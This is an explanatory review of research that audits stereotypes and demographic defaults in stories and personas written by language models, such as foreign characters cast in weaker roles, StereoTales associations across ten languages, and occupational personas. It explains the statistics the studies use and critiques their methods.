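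Only 210 of the 250,000 power-neutral stories, or 0.08%, had a foreign character. Nguyen and colleagues give the figure as 1.8% and compare it with the 14.3% of US residents who were born abroad, but 1.8% is the share among neutral stories that mention a foreign country. Even 0.08% isn't quite comparable with the census figure, because a 100-word story about an "American" doctor seldom includes the doctor's birthplace.

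In the power-laden stories, 8,919 foreign characters had the weaker role and 145 had the stronger one, a ratio of 61.5. No character from an African country had the stronger role. Italians made up 42% of the foreigners in the stronger role, and nearly all of them were teaching someone to cook Italian food.

These counts also suggest that the perpetual-foreigner plot applies to only a minority of the Marias and Juans in weaker roles, and that most seem to be outsiders only by name. The models wrote about 23,500 of these characters. Mexico was the most common country given for weaker characters, at 18.4%, or about 1,640 characters. Even if all of them were named Maria or Juan, they would make up only about 7% of the Marias and Juans. This count would miss any who come from elsewhere in Latin America or have "just moved" from a named city, as some may have.

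Nguyen and colleagues then grouped the countries by the roles their characters played:

| Countries | Most common role | Share of the group's characters |
|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee of a software developer | 59.3% |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient of a doctor | 57.5% |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient of a nurse | 50.5% |
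| France, Italy, Japan, Canada, Brazil and nine others | Friend who learns a life skill | 19.5% |
| Mexico, China, South Korea and four others | Struggling student in a language class | 17.7% |

They measured the variety of roles in each group with entropy, which is higher when characters are spread more evenly over the 150 possible roles:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of a group's characters in each role. The entropy was 2.75 for India's group, the same as if its characters were spread evenly over about 7 roles, and 4.66 for Mexico's, equivalent to about 25. A Kenyan character in these stories was probably ill, while the roles for French characters included friend, partner and poker student.

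### When the star student comes from Iran

The ratio of 61.5 has an obvious weakness because the prompts had already made the stronger character American, which left a model that followed them little room to put a foreigner in that role. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which the stronger character came from each of 195 countries in turn, for example "a star student from Iran". GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote 30 stories for each pairing of a country with one of the 50 power-laden prompts, 292,500 in all.

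When a prompt gave the stronger character a nationality, as with the Iranian star, models rarely made the weaker one a foreigner. Only 172 of the stories mentioned a character from another country, and that character always had the weaker role. Prompts that named the United States produced 21 of these, or 1.4% of the American stories. The rate for the other 194 countries combined was about 0.05%.

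The model was therefore about 27 times as likely to put a foreigner in the weaker role when the helper was American. This is good evidence that the pattern has something to do with the United States in particular, although it comes from only 21 stories and one small model. It doesn't show why the pattern exists. GPT-4.1 Nano may have learned a flattering story that Americans tell about themselves, or it may have learned that struggling newcomers are more common in countries with many immigrants.

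To rule out the change of model as the reason foreigners were so much rarer in the second study, Nguyen and colleagues compared its rate of 1.4% with 1.8% in the older stories and concluded that the models differed little. But the 1.8% is a share of all 500,000 stories, half of which had no weaker role to fill. Among the power-laden stories, the rate was 3.6%, more than twice the new one. The new model or the new wording, "from the United States" instead of "American", probably made some difference. This doesn't affect the comparison between countries, because the same model wrote all of those stories from the same templates.

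Putting people from poorer countries in the stronger role did not remove every stereotype. The researchers looked for phrases more typical of stories about the Global Majority, which they define as the 135 members of the Group of 77, a bloc of mostly developing countries. These stories had more mango trees, bustling markets and sparkling eyes, while stories about other countries had more final exams and coffee breaks. In one story, the capable character is an insurance agent in Kabul, but the setting is still portrayed as backward because he has to explain insurance to people who find it "a foreign concept".

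In October 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it had completed a pilot in which immigration officers practised interviewing refugees played by generative AI. The pilot partly motivated the study, because Nguyen and colleagues worry that officers could learn a narrow idea of what a refugee is like and who deserves asylum. They didn't have access to the system, and a 100-word story is very different from an interview. But if simulated Guatemalans are nearly always poor, sick and grateful, an officer might be less likely to believe a real applicant who is none of these things. An audit could check for such patterns by having the training system generate many applicants from each country and comparing their histories.

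### One plot for 236 countries

The studies so far count who is in a story, so they could miss defaults in the plot. Rettberg and Wigers (2025) looked at plots in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. They had GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, or 11,800 in total. Each prompt asked for a 1,500-word "potential" story from one of them, such as a "potential" American, Norwegian or Angolan story.

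Nearly all of the stories had the same plot. Someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community is losing touch with its traditions, and solves the problem by organising an event. In the typical American story, a woman returns from a stressful job in the city, saves the town with a festival and decides to stay. In Norway, a girl walks into the forest and meets spirits who warn her that people and nature are out of balance, but she too brings the village together. In one Ghanaian story, the young people are too absorbed in their smartphones to learn the old dances until the main character holds a festival.

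There were some exceptions. A few Indian characters wanted to leave their village for an education, though many later came back. The model also changed the scenery to suit the country, with fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Israel and Palestine. But it left out most real conflict and almost all romance.

Rettberg and Wigers argue that this sameness is a separate form of bias, because a model could represent every nationality in the right numbers and still give them all the same story. They suspect that it comes from American training data, and they compare the results to Hallmark films, American television movies known for their predictable plots. Their explanation is plausible, but they couldn't inspect the training data. The prompt may also have contributed, because it gave the model only a nationality to work with, and a plot about saving local traditions is one way to make a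 story feel Norwegian or Ghanaian. Asking for a Ghanaian crime story or a Norwegian office comedy might have led to more varied plots.

In the festival stories, unlike the rescue stories, Ghanaians, Angolans and Guatemalans solve their own communities' problems without an American doctor. GPT-4o mini is newer than the models that wrote the rescue stories, which could explain some of the difference, but its prompt also didn't ask for anyone to need help. A model can make a Guatemalan character a sick child by default in one kind of story and a local hero in another, so an audit that uses only one kind of prompt will miss the other default.

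## Stories that start from one stated trait

*StereoTales*, published by Le Jeune and colleagues in May 2026, tested newer models on a much wider range of situations. Each prompt stated one trait of the main character, such as a low income, and asked for a story of about 200 words. The model had to invent the character's other traits, such as how much schooling a poor character had.

The researchers combined 79 trait values, from 19 categories including age, religion, income and immigration status, with 36 situations to make 2,844 prompts in each of ten languages. Each of 23 models answered every prompt once, which produced about 654,000 stories. A single model wrote 360 stories about low-income characters, 36 in each language. Rich and poor characters appeared in the same situations, from playing golf to applying for food stamps, so the choice of situations can't explain differences between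 them. Four situations involve misconduct, such as robbing a grocery store, but the main results combine them with the rest.

The prompt asked for a story that "reveals many details" about the character's background and suggested 13 kinds of detail, including ethnicity, religion and immigration status. It therefore elicited most of the additions that the researchers call spontaneous, although the models could choose which details to include. If the prompt had simply asked for a story about a poor man, the story might never have mentioned his religion.

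Three small models from OpenAI and Google then labeled each story with a value, or "unknown", in every category. The researchers checked 30 English and French stories by hand. The models' values contradicted theirs about 5% of the time on average, but 13% of the time for immigration status and job field. The researchers describe no such check for the other eight languages. The categories include region of origin but not race, so the study can't show whether models write differently about Black and white Americans, who both count as North American.

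### From counts to associations

The analysis starts with a contingency table, which counts how often each stated value occurs with each value the model added. Suppose a model has written 300 stories that state an income and reveal the character's education:

| Stated income | Basic education | More than basic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Middle | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| High | 5 | 95 | 100 |
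| All | 75 | 225 | 300 |

Fisher's exact test checks whether chance could explain a table this uneven. A computer keeps the totals fixed and repeatedly shuffles the 75 characters with a basic education among the 300 stories. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a table at least as unlikely as the real one. Here the p-value would be close to zero, because a random shuffle would put about 25 of the 75 in the low-income row and almost never 60.

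With enough stories, even a trivial difference can pass this test, so the researchers also measured the strength of the association with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (*n* × *k*))

Here *n* is the number of stories, and *k* is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. χ² is the sum of (real count − expected count)²/expected count over every cell in the table, where the expected count is the one chance would produce. In this table χ² is 98.7, so V is √(98.7/300), or 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study used a version of V corrected for small samples and required at least 0.3/√*k*, which is 0.3 here.

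Each model also has 342 such tables, because each of the 19 categories can be the stated one, paired with each of the other 18. At the usual 5% cut-off, about 17 tables would look significant even if the categories were unrelated. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that depends on its rank. With 18 tests, the limit is 0.05/18 for the smallest, twice that for the next, and so on. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. The correction is meant to keep false findings to about 5% of all findings.

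If a table passes, the researchers test each of its cells to find which pairs of values are unusually common. They use a stricter correction here because the cells depend on one another. Finally, they require a lift of at least 2. For low income and basic education:

lift = share among low-income characters / share among all characters = 0.60/0.25 = 2.4

The pair counts as an association. High income and more than a basic education do not, because their lift is only 0.95/0.75, or 1.27.

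### What lift can miss

No group's share can exceed 100%, so a value that more than half of all characters have can never reach a lift of 2. The lift rule excludes some associations that raters considered harmful. When Le Jeune and colleagues dropped the rule and analyzed each language separately, they found a link between being Muslim and being an immigrant in all ten languages. Raters gave this link 4.3 out of 5 for harm, but its lift was only 1.6.

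The maximum lift also depends on how many values the stated trait has. It is 3 for three equally large income groups and 2 for two equally large groups, such as urban and rural. A lift of 2 can therefore mean a perfect association for one trait and a moderate one for another.

A very high lift can come from very few stories. One model had a lift of 116.7 for children being asexual. A lift that high is possible only if stories about children make up at most 1 in 117 of the stories that stated an age and revealed a sexual orientation. Each model wrote 2,160 stories with a stated age, so at most 18 stories about children can have revealed an orientation. A few extraction errors could easily produce this result.

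Lift also can't detect a default that is the same for every trait. If a model made 90% of its characters men for each trait, the lift for men would always be 1. The raw counts do show such defaults. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote about women 60% of the time and its GPT-5 Mini wrote about men 60% of the time, so the company that made a model is a poor guide to the model's default gender.

### Shared and rare associations

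The researchers found 784 associations when they pooled the languages and 1,469 when they analysed each language separately. Many were in both sets, leaving 1,580 distinct associations. A panel of British raters judged 118 of the 784 pooled associations harmful. These are some of them:

| Stated trait | What models added more often | Models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | 2.6 |
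| Non-binary | Job in the arts | 23 | 2.9 |
| Conservative | Retired | 23 | 2.7 |
| Job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 | 3.5 |
| Jewish | Job in business, finance or law | 9 | 2.4 |
| Woman | Administrative support job | 3 | 2.5 |
| Low income | Muslim | 1 | 2.1 |

Of the 118 associations, only 6 appeared in all 23 models, 24 appeared in at least half, and 32 appeared in just one. Those 32 are the least certain, because an association entered the list if any model produced it, and a false finding is unlikely to recur across many models.

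The link between Jewish people and finance is much better established, since it appears in several models and in both directions. The lifts differ because the prompts do. Stories that state a job are spread over 11 fields, so a lift can go much higher than in stories that state an income. Even with a lift of 8.8, Jewish characters can be a small minority of those in business, finance or law. If 0.5% of all characters with a stated job were Jewish, 4.4% of the characters in those fields would be.

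The number of harmful associations per model ranged from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models with higher scores on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, tended to have more of these associations (a rank correlation of 0.48 across 21 models). Models that write better may include more details about a character, which leaves fewer "unknown" values and makes associations easier to detect, so the correlation doesn't necessarily mean that higher-scoring models are more prejudiced.

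In a separate experiment with fewer prompts, Le Jeune and colleagues told the models not to rely on stereotypes, and the number of associations fell from 393 to 327. Harmful ones fell from 94 to 81, but that drop wasn't statistically significant after correction. Asking for "fairness and objectivity" instead made no measurable difference.

### The language of the prompt

Changing the language of the prompt changed where the characters came from. Among characters with a known origin, 84% were South Asian in Hindi stories and 80% were Latin American in Portuguese ones. In English stories, 37% were Latin American and 33% North American. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained models to represent Latin Americans in the United States. But the percentages leave out characters of unknown origin, and a story may also be more likely to mention a character's origin when the character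 comes from somewhere else.

The harmful associations varied by language too. English stories linked Latin American immigrants with less education, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages tied to developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch shared many associations. Typically, about half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages, while benign ones tended to appear in more.

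Some of this variation could come from small samples. A model wrote only 36 stories per trait in each language, so a real association could easily miss the significance cut-off. Suppose an association is equally strong in all ten languages but has only a 15% chance of passing in each. If it passes in any language, there is a 78% chance that it passes in only one or two, which would make it look specific to them. The overlap between French, Italian and Dutch is better evidence of a real difference, because it usually remained when the researchers resampled the associations.

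Le Jeune and colleagues also conclude that prompting a model in a language increases harmful associations about minorities in the places where people speak it, but their evidence supports this only for some minorities. They had enough data for 26 tests. Seven showed a significant increase, including for Latin Americans in English, Jewish people in French and Middle Eastern people in Dutch. Four showed a decrease, and 15 showed no clear difference. Muslims counted as a minority in eight languages, and none showed a significant increase for them.

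Three of the four decreases were about Christians, in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Le Jeune and colleagues think the word "Christian" leads models to write about a different kind of person in each language. In English stories, 46% of Christian characters were Latin American and 78% had low incomes, so a stereotype about poor immigrants can show up as one about Christians. This explanation is plausible, but many of the situations involve hardship, so the 78% would be more informative alongside the figure for characters of other religions.

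Another study suggests that the effect of language depends on the model. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages from three small open models. The gender patterns of Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B were similar in most languages, while the English patterns of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B often had little in common with its patterns in other languages. An English audit could therefore be a better guide to output in other languages for some models than for others.

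### Models as judges of their own stories

The same 23 models rated how harmful each of the 1,580 associations was. Every model rated some of the associations it had produced as harmful. In the company article *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation*, Le Jeune and Rivera Campos (2026) take this to mean that models know what is harmful but generate it anyway.

A simpler explanation is that the model has different information when it writes and when it judges. When it writes about a poor woman who left school early, it can't see its other 359 stories about poor people, and there may be nothing wrong with this one. When it judges, it reads in the prompt that low-income characters have a basic education unusually often. A model that checks each story before showing it to the user would therefore miss most of these patterns. It can help judge them only after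 someone has counted the characters' traits across many stories.

Standard bias tests have the same gap. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, a question-answering test for social stereotypes, but had the most harmful associations of the three Anthropic models. BBQ can show that a model avoids stereotyped answers, but it doesn't measure what kinds of people the model writes about over hundreds of stories.

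When the models judged whether an association was harmful, they agreed with the human panel 77% of the time on average. A judge that called every association benign would have done better on the pooled associations, because 85% of them were benign. The rank correlation of 0.62 mentioned earlier is better evidence that the models can tell more harmful associations from less harmful ones. But it compares average ratings, and the correlations for individual models were lower, from 0.45 to 0.57.

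Averaging several models therefore helps, but nearly all the model families underrated stereotypes about education, employment and income, which are among the categories with the most harmful associations. The average errors were small, at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, so they matter mainly in borderline cases. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) found that 12 models' judgments of BBQ scenarios departed from human values more often when the answer reflected a less harmful stereotype, typically about an advantaged group such as men.

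A model's approval of its own associations is also a poor measure of fairness. In *Phare*, an earlier study of 17 models, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) calculated a "self-coherency" score, the percentage of a model's associations that it did not label as stereotypes. A model that produced stereotypes but labeled none of them as such would get a perfect score.

### Who decides what is harmful

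The human panel consisted of 247 UK residents, 90% of them white. Each rated 50 associations, and each association got about eight ratings. The raters saw each association stated in English but did not see the stories. They judged separately whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype and whether it was common in real life.

Le Jeune and colleagues used only British raters because a global panel would have disagreed more, but that disagreement would have been useful in a study of ten languages. British raters may not recognise an insulting stereotype from India, and the categories don't include caste, so the study would miss prejudice about it. The researchers call their counts a lower bound for this reason. But British raters could also object to a pattern that people elsewhere consider harmless, so the error could go either way. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) gives some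 support for expecting an undercount, since it found that people from Western, rich and democratic countries generally labelled fewer items offensive.

An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4, meaning "agree". The researchers consider this cut-off conservative, but it can hide sharp disagreement among raters. If three people give a 1 and four give a 4, the median is 4 although the average is 2.7. One association on the harmful list, between being heterosexual and being politically centrist, had an average rating of 3.0, which is neutral.

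So few ratings also make borderline results unreliable. If 40% of British people would call an association harmful, there is a 29% chance that at least four of seven random raters would do so, which would put it on the list. The count of 118 could therefore change noticeably with another panel from the same country. The instructions may also have influenced at least one result. They included a link between basic education and conservative politics as an example that "could be seen as reinforcing a harmful stereotype", and the raters then judged that link harmful.

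Many of the harmful associations may also be true of the population. The panel thought that 26 of the 50 associations with the highest average ratings were common in real life and 18 were not, and gave no clear answer for the rest. They thought, for example, that non-binary people often work in the arts, but not that Jewish people often work in finance. These are the raters' beliefs, which may be wrong.

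Le Jeune and colleagues reasonably argue that even a true pattern can do harm if a model repeats it constantly, for instance by almost never writing about a poor person with a degree. But the study has no real-world figures, so it can't show whether models copy a pattern or exaggerate it. A researcher could compare the lift of 2.6 for low income and basic education with the same figure from a national survey, after weighting the three income groups equally, as the prompts did. It would be hard to choose which country's survey to use, though, because the study pools stories from ten languages.

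### A study by a company that sells AI testing

Six of the seven researchers work for Giskard, which sells AI testing, and the company's article ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Giskard benefits if customers believe that standard tests miss serious problems. The full paper reports several results that don't support that belief. For example, most of the predictions about minorities did not reach statistical significance.

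The company article is less careful. Le Jeune and Rivera Campos say all 23 models linked high income with being Jewish, but the paper found that link in 10. They give the harmful associations as 118 of 1,580 instead of 118 of 784. They also say that prompting in Arabic produced more harmful associations about Christians and fewer about Muslims. In the paper, those about Christians fell and those about Muslims did not change significantly.

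Outsiders can check the paper's findings because the researchers released the stories, extracted profiles and ratings. Generating and classifying the stories cost $5,608 in model fees, but much of the checking would not require repeating that work. For example, Hindi speakers could verify the profiles extracted from the Hindi stories and then rate the associations themselves.

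## Invented workers in 41 occupations

Product designers use personas, which are invented profiles, to keep particular kinds of users in mind, and a language model can now write thousands of them in a day. In *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. The prompt was "Generate a profile for:" followed by a job and "in the United States". Each profile had to include a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and short biography, so the models gave gender and ethnicity because they were asked to.

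GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral Medium each wrote 10,000 profiles for each of the 41 occupations, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000 for each. That comes to about 1.27 million, although the researchers give the total as over 1.5 million. Every profile came from a separate request, so a model couldn't use its earlier profiles to adjust the mix of men and women. With samples this large, chance explains very little of the results, but they depend on one wording of the prompt.

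### The same worker, thousands of times

In a revised version, *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden and colleagues call the main pattern modal generation, meaning that nearly every persona for a job gets the most likely value. They measure this with top-1 share and entropy.

Top-1 share is the percentage of personas that have the most common value. If 9,500 of 10,000 invented nurses are women, it is 95%. Entropy, which Nguyen and colleagues used for the variety of roles in stories, takes every value into account. For an even split between men and women, it is:

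−(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit

For a 95/5 split, it is:

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

If every persona has the same gender, the entropy is 0. With only two values, entropy and top-1 share always rank splits in the same order of lopsidedness, but they can differ for race, which has more values. If 70% of a model's chefs are Hispanic, the top-1 share is 70% however the rest are divided. The entropy is 0.88 bits if the other 30% are all white and 1.36 bits if they are divided equally among three groups.

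In two of the four models, workers in the typical occupation were all the same gender (an entropy of 0). Gemini 2.5's workers were more racially varied overall, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

Some gaps between the personas and the real workforce are also large enough to imply modal generation. The Hispanic share of Mistral's nurse practitioners was 92 percentage points above the real figure, so at least 92% of these personas were Hispanic, compared with at most 8% of real nurse practitioners. By the same reasoning, at least 87% of Mistral's biologists and 82% of DeepSeek's librarians were Asian.

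Low entropy doesn't prove bias, because some real jobs are almost entirely male or female. It can also be a sensible result of answering one request at a time. Suppose 60% of workers in a job are women. A model that always writes about a woman will match the gender of a randomly chosen worker 60% of the time. A model that writes about women 60% of the time will match it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The first model matches individual workers more often, but none of the workers it invents are men.

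### Gaps between the personas and the workforce

Averaged over the 41 jobs and four models, the white share of the personas was 31 percentage points below the official US figures for 2023, and the Black share was 9 points below. The Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share 12 points above.

The 9-point loss for Black people is proportionally much the larger of the two, because they make up only about an eighth of the workforce. Invented Black workers were nearly absent from many jobs, and those GPT-4 generated were mainly security guards and bus drivers.

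The white figure is partly an artefact of how the official statistics count people. The four gaps add up to −11, but they would add up to roughly zero if every person had one label. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that publishes the workforce figures, lists people of any race as Hispanic, so a Hispanic housekeeper who also reports being white counts in both groups. The models could give a persona more than one label but did so less than 1% of the time, so an invented Hispanic housekeeper almost never counted as white.

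This overlap is large. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries* for 2025, the counts work out as follows:

| Group | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| White | 75.5% |
| Black | 12.9% |
| Asian | 7.6% |
| Hispanic, of any race | 19.9% |
| Total | 115.8% |

At least 15.8% of workers therefore appear twice, most of them as both Hispanic and white. A model that copied the workforce perfectly but gave each person one label, with "Hispanic" taking priority, would seem to underrepresent white people by nearly that much. Judging by the sum of the four gaps, the overlap in the 41 jobs was probably closer to 11 points. Double counting may account for between a third and a half of the 31-point white gap. The remaining gap is still large, and double counting affects the Black gap much less.

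The overlap also explains most of an apparent shortage of mixed-race people. Van der Linden and colleagues estimated the share of workers in each job with more than one label by adding up the four groups' percentages and subtracting 100. The models fell 10 to 40 points short of this estimate, but the researchers point out that it mainly counts Hispanic workers who also report a race. The personas were almost never mixed-race. The official tables for each job don't show how many workers are, say, both Black and white, so we can't tell from them how many personas should have been mixed-race.

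### Shift and exaggeration

An average gap can hide opposite errors in different jobs. Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the workers in three jobs. If women make up 30%, 60% and 90% of the workers a model invents for those jobs, the model has raised every share by 10 points. If the model's shares are 5%, 50% and 95%, it has exaggerated the existing differences between the jobs, even though its average gap is zero.

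To separate these two patterns, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve for each group and model:

log(*m*/(1 − *m*)) = α + β(*b* − *b*₀)

Here *m* is the group's share of the personas for a job, *b* is its share of real workers in that job, and *b*₀ is its real share in the median job. The intercept, α, gives the group's share of personas in the median job. The slope, β, shows how quickly that share rises with the group's real share.

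Women hold about 36% of the positions in the median job. For GPT-4, α is −0.13, which converts to a share of 1/(1 + e^0.13), or 47%. GPT-4 therefore shifted that job towards women by about 11 points. The published coefficients also allow a calculation of what each curve predicts for other jobs:

| Real share of women | GPT-4 | Mistral Medium | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 12% |
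| 50% | 88% | 92% | 97% | 51% |
| 80% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 89% |

All four curves exaggerate the real gender gaps between occupations, with too few women in the job where they are rare and too many in the job where they are common. GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek generate mostly female personas once women hold about 37% of the real jobs in an occupation, while Gemini does so at 50%.

The researchers convert the slopes into a score that makes this exaggeration look small. DeepSeek's score for women is only 0.19 above a perfectly accurate model's, and they conclude that none of the models adds much gender stereotyping. But the score appears to average the steepness of the curve over nearly the whole range of jobs. The share of women a model produces can rise only from 0% to 100%, and women's real share already covers most of that range, so even a model that switched abruptly from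 all men to all women wouldn't score much higher than an accurate one.

A smooth curve also gives the wrong prediction for some individual jobs. In several, the models' default gender was the opposite of the real majority. For example, most of the invented chefs and engineers were women. Women hold far fewer than 37% of real engineering jobs, so both the curves and the idea of exaggeration predict that nearly all the invented engineers would be men. The models also overrepresented women among software developers, biologists and authors, and men among truck drivers, electricians and construction workers. The researchers suggest that readers might see the extra women in professional jobs as aspirational.

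For race, the gap at the median job can be quite different from the average gap:

| Group | Average gap over all jobs | Gap at the median job | Slope score compared with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +0.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | +2.10 |

The models overrepresented Asian workers mostly in a few jobs, such as biologist, where they made nearly everyone Asian. At the median job, the share of Asian workers was slightly below the official figure for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek. Only Gemini's share was much higher, by 12.6 percentage points.

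At the median job, Black people are about 11% of real workers but 0.3% of the personas, which the researchers describe as near-erasure. The negative slope score for Black workers technically counts as "stereotype reduction", because the models' share rises more slowly than the real share. That label is misleading because the models' share stays close to zero, which makes the curve flat.

Neither a developer's country nor its grade in a published AI safety index predicted these patterns. GPT-4 and Gemini both come from American companies graded C, but at the median job Gemini's white share was 44 percentage points too low and GPT-4's was 24.

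### Why the figures for women disagree

The paper measures whether the models wrote about too many women in three ways, which give different results. On average across all jobs, the models modestly overrepresented women. At the median job, three models overrepresented them by 7 to 11 points, while Gemini underrepresented them by 7.6 points. When the researchers pooled all four models, women were underrepresented by 6.1 points.

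The average and the intercept disagree partly because they cover different jobs. The average covers all 41, while the intercept is the curve's value at the median job, where women are 36% of workers. Gemini's curve puts the share of women too low there and too high in jobs held mostly by women, as expected if the model exaggerates each job's majority gender. Its negative intercept therefore doesn't mean that it wrote about too few women overall.

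This doesn't explain the pooled figure, which is for the same median job. There, the four models' gaps average almost 5 points too many women. A likely cause of the difference is the robust regression, which gives less weight to jobs that might distort the curve. For Gemini, an ordinary regression puts women's share at the median job at 37%, slightly above the real figure, while the robust one puts it at 28%. The weighting alone moved the estimate by 9 points, from too many women to too few. It may have shifted the pooled estimate in the same way, but the coefficients for individual models aren't enough to confirm this.

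The significance tests also don't show whether a model's share differs from the real one, because they test whether α differs from zero, which corresponds to a share of 50%. So DeepSeek's Hispanic share at the median job gets the highest significance mark even though it is within half a percentage point of the official figure. The safest conclusion about gender is that all four models exaggerated the differences between jobs, and that three of them also switched to mostly women before the real share of women reached 50%.

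Gadhia and colleagues, who followed OLMo 3 through its training, found a similar combination. After its initial training, the model already overrepresented women relative to 2025 workforce figures in nearly all of 84 occupations. Later training widened this gap in most of the 15 occupations they studied closely, but the model still wrote mostly about men in the most male-dominated ones. Compared with an artist, a secretary had 8.2 times the odds of being a woman, and a carpenter had 0.006 times the odds.

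A uniform shift in odds can produce this result. Multiplying the odds by 3.14, the figure for the last stage of training, raises the share of women from 40% to 68% in one job but only from 1% to 3% in another. A developer could therefore make a model write about women much more often overall while female carpenters remain rare.

### Personas as users and survey respondents

A writer who needs one housekeeper for a story may not care that the model gives everyone else the same one. The repetition matters more when a company generates a hundred housekeepers to test a scheduling app. With Gemini's default, the company could easily get a hundred Hispanic personas, although nearly half of real housekeepers are not Hispanic. The size of the set would make it seem more varied than it is.

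Modal generation can also bias a simulated survey. Suppose 60% of the people in a job are women, and 70% of the women and 50% of the men support a new shift system. Real support is 62% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%). If every persona is a woman and the model simulates women's opinions perfectly, the survey will show 70% support. With 10,000 personas, the usual margin of error would be less than 1 point, even though the result would be 8 points too high.

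Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from groups with too few respondents. This correction is impossible if the personas include no men. The survey also can't show whether men and women disagree.

Personas with the right mix of people might still be unrealistic in other ways. The four models ranked jobs by salary fairly accurately, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.80 with official earnings. But in the real data, men typically earned about $7,000 a year more than women in the same occupation, while the typical gap among the personas was zero. Someone using these personas to study pay would find a workforce that was heavily divided by gender but paid men and women equally.

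### Giving models their own explanations

One proposed remedy is to show a model the pattern in its output, ask it to explain the pattern, and include that explanation in the next prompt. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. They asked each model for 24 short stories about people in each of 25 broad occupational groups, using three kinds of prompt:

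- The plain prompt asked only that each character have an ethnicity and a gender.
- The balance prompt asked for "an equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders".
- The explanation prompt asked for equal proportions of ethnicities, and of genders within each ethnicity, and told the model to consider its own explanation of the earlier imbalance.

The target was equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of characters of European, African, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander descent. This differs from matching each group's share of the workforce. For example, if 20% of the characters were Hispanic, that would roughly match the official workforce figures but fall short of the 25% target.

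With the plain prompt, 51.5% of each model's characters were women, so there was little overall gender imbalance to correct. The researchers also counted the occupational groups in which a model wrote about exactly 12 women and 12 men:

| Groups with 12 women and 12 men | Plain prompt | Balance prompt | Explanation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
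| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

Explanations helped only Claude on this measure. Llama did better with a simple request for balance, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse with its explanation than with no instruction. It wrote about more women than men in 68% of the groups.

The results for ethnicity were better. The plain stories had too many Asian and Pacific Islander characters and too few of African or Hispanic descent. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share of characters that would have to change to reach the target (the total variation distance) fell from 23.5% with the plain prompt to 20.3% with the explanation, an improvement of less than one character in a set of 24 stories.

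Dimgba and colleagues then divided the characters into eight groups by ethnicity and gender. A perfectly balanced set would have three characters from each, which gives a ratio of 1. These are the highest and lowest average ratios:

| Model | Balance prompt | Explanation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 to 0.5 | 1.3 to 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.8 to 0.6 | 1.3 to 0.85 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.0 to 0.65 | 1.8 to 0.63 |

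Claude's most common group fell from about 5.4 of every 24 characters to 3.9, and its least common group rose from 1.5 to 2.1. The overall improvement was statistically significant for all three models, though GPT-4 Turbo's least common group became slightly rarer.

It isn't clear that the explanations caused this improvement. Unlike the balance prompt, the explanation prompt also asked for gender balance within each ethnicity, which is what the eight groups measure. A fair test would need a fourth prompt with this more specific request but no explanation.

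The explanations are also weak evidence of why a model wrote what it did. The researchers gave the model the distribution before asking about it, so a plausible explanation would agree with the results. When they asked without giving details, they often got superficial answers about training data. In one response, GPT-4 Turbo wrote that it couldn't see the stories, then offered possible reasons anyway. Dimgba and colleagues regard the explanations as useful clues to patterns in the output, but not as human-like reasoning.

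A larger obstacle for persona tools is that the method relies on writing 24 stories in one reply. A model that has already written about six Asian engineers in that reply can make the seventh engineer Hispanic. When each persona comes from a separate request, as in the audit of 41 jobs, the model has no earlier personas to balance against. An instruction to be balanced could then change its default from one group to another without producing a mixture.

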